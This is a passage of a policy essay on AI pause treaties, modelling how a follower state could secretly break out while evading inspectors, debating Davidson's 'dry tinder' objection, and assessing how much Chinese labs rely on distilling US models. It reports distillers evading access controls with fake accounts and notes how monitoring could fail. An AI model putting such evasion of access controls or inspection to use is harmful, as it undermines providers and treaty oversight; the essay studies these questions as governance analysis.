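| 6 | 2 | 10.25 |
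| 12 | 4 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 8 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 16 | 5.74 |

Neither country's AI has improved by month 24, and the visible gap is the same, but the leader has less than half as long to respond. Catch-up time falls much more slowly than compute grows because, at the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying, which does not depend on compute in this model.

A fixed standard for how quickly inspectors must detect a breakout therefore becomes less adequate over time. Detection within ten months is soon enough when the pause begins, but a year later the follower would pass the leader before inspectors detected the breakout.

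Gan then asks when both countries would choose to keep the agreement. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, which takes more monitoring as catch-up time shrinks. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive when catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. If restarting takes the leader two months, monitoring becomes too expensive after 10.9 months.

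Monitoring that is just good enough to deter cheating can still fail to catch most attempts in time. At the threshold in Gan's example, inspectors have only a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret breakout in time. If a government tried anyway, perhaps because it valued winning more than in the model, it would have a 68 percent chance of success.

Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and the starting figures of six and 12 months come from the AI Futures Project's judgment, not from chip counts or data on real countries. The 18.9-month limit depends on how much the two governments value survival and control, and the numbers used for this are not based on evidence. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to 10.9 months.

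The model also treats being overtaken at the frozen level as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the final stage first after it restarts. The follower's temporary lead is therefore decisive only if the follower can use it to do something important.

The bigger problem for hidden chips is that Gan assumes the secret follower runs its whole national programme. That assumption fits a country that fools inspectors at its declared data centres, or one that breaks out openly while its rival hesitates. A hidden project with 1 percent of the follower's compute would do its own research at a tenth of the speed under the square-root rule. In the simplified example, catch-up time would rise from 12 months to about 28, assuming the project could still copy as quickly.

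That assumption is doubtful for frontier pretraining, which takes a lot of compute even for someone who knows the method. It is more realistic for post-training, since fine-tuning on another model's answers takes little compute. Public weights and published recipes would make copying faster in Gan's terms. A 10 percent increase in copying speed, or in the follower's own research, would shorten the 12 months by about 0.6 months. Halving the copying speed would add 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add only 1.3 months.

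Catch-up time also depends on how closely matched the countries are. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, even at the start. Gan's test then fails at the baseline cost of monitoring, but an agreement could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

### Permitted chips in an open breakout

Tom Davidson's objection to Plan A concerns the same growth in compute on a larger scale. Plan A pauses most improvements in methods from about 2030 but lets data centres grow, on the view that larger models with readable reasoning are safer than more efficient models whose reasoning can't be read. Davidson, who writes for Forethought, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because they are safe while the agreement holds but would speed up AI development if it fails.

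His estimate starts from the scenario's own figures:

1. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and by another hundredfold by 2040.
2. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster.
3. A breakout in 2033 would therefore run 25 times faster than one without the extra chips, and a breakout in 2040 about 600 times faster.
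4. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

A country could also adopt, all at once, published methods that the agreement had banned. Other countries could do the same, so each might break out for fear that another would do so first.

Sixteen times more compute makes research about seven times faster under the rule Davidson uses and four times faster under Gan's. The results differ more than the rules do because Gan's follower relies mostly on copying, so its catch-up time only halves, while Davidson applies the whole increase to a project already at the frontier.

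The weakest step is the extension to 600 times. One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that more compute can't speed up an attempt that takes a week to give a result. Another argued that AI systems can produce ideas much faster than people but learn new skills slowly, because developers have to retrain them with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's training, which took hundreds of rounds in sequence, supports both points on a small scale. A breakout that needed several such runs in a row could hardly finish in a day, but it might finish in weeks, which would still leave governments very little time to act.

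Davidson raised this problem when he commented on a draft of *Plan A*. The scenario's main answer is what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country puts nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from the other country. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also cites this idea, along with the scenario's supplementary material, as the response to the problem.

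Davidson doubts that this would work quickly enough. Inspectors might take days to be sure of a violation, and by then the country could have copied its weights and methods elsewhere, prepared to defend its data centres, or disabled the mechanism that stops the chips.

Davidson is most worried that the other government would choose not to act. If America cheated and China responded as planned, both would lose their data centres and have to destroy the factories and robots that could rebuild them. China would come out relatively weaker, because the chips each country kept in storage would be in roughly their old proportions. Davidson estimates that China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, so China might prefer to race.

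Gan's model has a similar difficulty. With the scenario's 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the follower breaking the agreement. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and rising monitoring costs end the agreement at month 10.4.

The other answer is that extra permitted chips make a secret breakout less dangerous, because the hidden project falls further behind everyone else. Davidson's alternative would reverse the plan by freezing chip and data centre construction and letting methods improve slowly. That would lengthen an open breakout but probably shorten a secret one, because better methods leak and hidden chips can use them. To limit this, he proposes better security, a preference for methods that only work on very large clusters, and chips designed to run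 the permitted software much better than a hidden project's chips could.

Post-training that needs few chips makes that last set of measures harder to carry out. R1's recipe worked on 512 chips and its results transferred to much smaller models, so a rule that favoured methods for very large clusters would have to exclude the kind of progress that DeepSeek made. Plan A suggests that a version limiting compute instead of methods could be easier to enforce, and that someone should develop it. Davidson isn't sure which version is safer, but he would start by limiting chips, because a government can build more data centres later and would find it very hard to destroy ones it already depends on.

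## Whether a secret programme could repeat the gains without a public frontier to learn from

DeepSeek built R1 while stronger American models were on sale and after OpenAI had shown that long reasoning worked. Other Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier under similar conditions. A treaty that capped training would stop anyone from releasing a better model, so a secret programme would eventually run out of things to copy. How much this would slow a Chinese programme depends on how much of China's progress came from following the United States.

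### How far behind China would be on its own

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. Other measures differ on whether the gap is growing. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and found the gap widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap.

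All these figures show how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. Breakout time depends instead on how long the follower would need to reach today's best model. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that is a forecast and less certain.

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States closely. The author calls this following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank:

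1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how ability has grown with compute in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The evidence for this includes DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on R1's answers.
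4. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch AI measures.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also produces AI podcasts, reports the same estimate in terms of chips, saying that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

The figure of 13 months is plausible. Training compute at the frontier has been growing about fourfold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. Together these make a twelvefold annual gain, so a 16-fold gain takes a little over 13 months. But this assumes that the follower's methods improve as fast as the leader's. A programme that also lost access to the leader's methods would fall further behind.

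The figure for distillation is much less certain, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence for it scarce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that copying R1 reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on a science test and by orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Across a wider range of tasks, Epoch AI weakly guesses that the saving is several-fold, which would fit IFP's estimate of fourfold.

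The match with the measured gap doesn't prove much either. Anything else that helped Chinese labs, such as better engineering or training aimed at benchmarks, would also narrow the gap, and this method could wrongly count its effect as distillation. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs are more efficient, because American labs can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers.

The headline figures also seem to leave out two corrections that the author favours. American companies often keep their best models private for months, which the author thinks adds about two months to the lead, and China also follows in ways other than distillation. With both corrections, China would be 8 or 9 months behind now and more than 15 months behind if it were not following. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, puts the current gap lower, at three to six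 months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates there that it could almost double without distillation. The gap roughly doubles in both estimates, though they may rely on the same thin evidence.

### The dispute over distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models, and some, including OpenAI, sell tools that let customers do it, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. American companies object when rivals use deception or get around access controls to copy a model on a large scale.

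OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which compiles the earlier counts, warns that they are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

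Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Fudan University's commentary *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that it explains their progress. Distillation is common in China, and a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that it had spread from research into industry.

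How well a secret programme could do without a public frontier depends partly on how much distillation helps. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. It also wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation, so it has an interest in a high estimate of how much distillation helps.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) makes the strongest case that developers depend little on copying other models' answers. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that copied answers mostly help a model start reasoning, and that the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a developer can do without copied answers. Each lab still has to solve the harder problems of building varied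 training tasks and scoring the results reliably. Chinese labs could also pay Chinese experts to write worked examples, as American labs pay theirs, but copying from a model is cheaper and easier.

Beren is right that reinforcement learning doesn't need another model's answers, but this doesn't explain how labs with a sixteenth of the compute stay within about seven months of the leaders. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese lab that had to make the same gains alone would face the steeply rising costs that Ord measured. Beren thinks reinforcement learning needs surprisingly few steps, which was true for R1 but may not be at today's frontier.

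Other observers think distillation matters but doesn't explain most of the progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as fairly harmless work, such as using a model to clean up existing data, and calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed very mixed. Kyle Chan testified to the House committee on China that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs make real innovations.

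### Borrowed methods and second-hand training tasks

A follower also learns which methods work. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible can itself help. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a person familiar with DeepSeek as saying that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars.

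Epoch AI doubts that borrowed methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Leaders can borrow methods from followers too, and a follower that learns of a new method still has to train a new model, which may take three months. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so following others hasn't spared them most of the compute that research requires.

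Training tasks are the least studied of these channels. ChinaTalk reports that frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, and that sellers often offer them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A lab that waits can train on the same tasks for less. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months this is worth.

### China's chips and the November 2026 rule

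China gets American chips by buying the permitted ones, by smuggling and by renting. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, with renting as the biggest channel. In one case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet might have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

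A separate ChinaTalk analysis estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 and about a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models.

| China's AI compute, November 2026 | H100-equivalents | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad, usable for frontier training | about 1.2 million | ChinaTalk's model |
| All compute usable for frontier training | about 3.6 million | Three times the rented amount |
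| All AI compute | about 6 million | Five times the rented amount, if nearly all rented chips are in large clusters |

ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. A secret programme could best use chips inside China, because a treaty would put foreign data centres under inspection. IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. Access to foreign chips therefore reduces China's disadvantage considerably.

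The US Commerce Department issued a rule on rented compute on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the site gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. Existing providers have 90 days to get one. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of services such as video apps. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of the tracked chips are, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials read the exemption broadly, much of that capacity could escape the rule.

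ChinaTalk estimates that each 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would mean a delay of five or six months. The model covers only compute, and ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on model ability because Chinese labs can also copy others' work. It is unsure whether the department will enforce the rule, and the chips already leak through intermediaries.

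The rule barely affects post-training on the scale of R1. DeepSeek used 512 chips, which is below the threshold, so a Chinese company could legally rent enough chips abroad to repeat it.

### What a freeze would take away

ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months applies to a race in which the leader keeps advancing. Under a treaty, the leader stops and the follower keeps what it has already learned. The MIRI draft also lets companies keep running existing models, so a secret programme could continue copying the best of them unless their owners restricted access.

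| Channel | Up to the level of the best existing model | Beyond that level |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Continues while the programme can reach strong models | No stronger model to copy |
| Methods | Published ones remain available, and others may leak | The programme has to find its own |
| Training tasks | Existing ones remain available, perhaps more cheaply | The programme has to build its own |
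| Rented chips | Inspectors watch them | Inspectors watch them |

If China's progress has come mostly from following American labs, R1's cost is a poor guide to what a secret programme would spend. DeepSeek paid for the last step after OpenAI had shown which direction to take. A programme trying to pass a frozen frontier would also have to pay to find that direction, without rivals' releases to show which experiments are worth running. ChinaTalk makes a related argument about delayed releases. If distillation and other ways of following are worth six months of progress to China, and American companies delay each new model by an extra six months, Chinese labs lose access to about six months of newer models and the gap may stay much the same.

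IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. Even with the help of distillation, Chinese labs are behind the American frontier by a factor of about four in compute. If their chips stayed the same and their methods improved threefold a year, they would need about 15 months to close that gap. A hidden project with a hundredth of their chips would need about four years more. If less publishing meant that methods took two years to improve threefold, both periods would double.

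That estimate assumes that the hidden project has to train its model from scratch, but it could download one instead. SCSP puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 points on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, at 158. The gap between American and Chinese models was about 26 points in September 2023. Whatever Moonshot gained by following American labs is now in weights that anyone can download. A secret programme could start from those weights and apply a published recipe for reinforcement learning, which would take few chips. It may start further behind than Epoch's index suggests, however. Tom's Hardware reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47.

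So how useful a freeze is depends on what level of ability the treaty is meant to prevent. If that level is near today's best models, open weights and published methods bring a secret programme most of the way, and stopping new releases would not delay it much. If the level is well beyond them, the programme would need tasks and methods that nobody has published, and probably far more compute than R1 took. The follower in Gan's model slows down in the same way once there is less left to copy. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) asks what the gap would look like if America slowed down, and divides China's abilities into those it developed at home and those it got from the United States.

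### Results from labs that lose access

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun something like a test of whether others can repeat the gains without learning from frontier models. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

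If distillation was worth half the expected lead, Chinese models released in 2027 should fall noticeably further behind, and the first reports suggest they will. Tom's Hardware wrote in late November that DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with the new defences and that the gap could grow to nine months. But it also reported that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it lacked chips. The new defences and the rental rule came within weeks of each other, so a wider gap won't by itself show which one caused it.

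If Chinese models fell behind, comparing their mathematics with their coding could help show whether the cause was a shortage of chips or greater difficulty distilling frontier models. Hiding a model's reasoning makes its mathematical ability hard to copy, because the reasoning is most of what a copier wants. It protects coding ability less, since a developer who uses Claude as a coding agent can still see each file it edits and each test it runs. A shortage of chips should hurt both subjects, so if Chinese models fell behind much faster in mathematics than in coding, harder distillation would be the likelier cause.

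ByteDance may provide another comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost, as paraphrased by AI Under Heaven, gives the further reason that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. If ByteDance keeps pace with Chinese rivals that still distil and have similar numbers of chips, distillation matters less than IFP estimates, though outsiders would have to trust that the company obeys its own ban.

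A developer could also test whether a model can learn to reason without a teacher model by training it from scratch on text with no AI-written answers and then using only reinforcement learning. Beren says Microsoft tried this training method with a recent model, but doubts that it removed every example of machine reasoning, because such examples are now common on the internet. Testing whether a small programme could advance beyond a frozen frontier would require a lab with a few thousand chips and no access to stronger models to start from today's open weights and try to beat the best public model.
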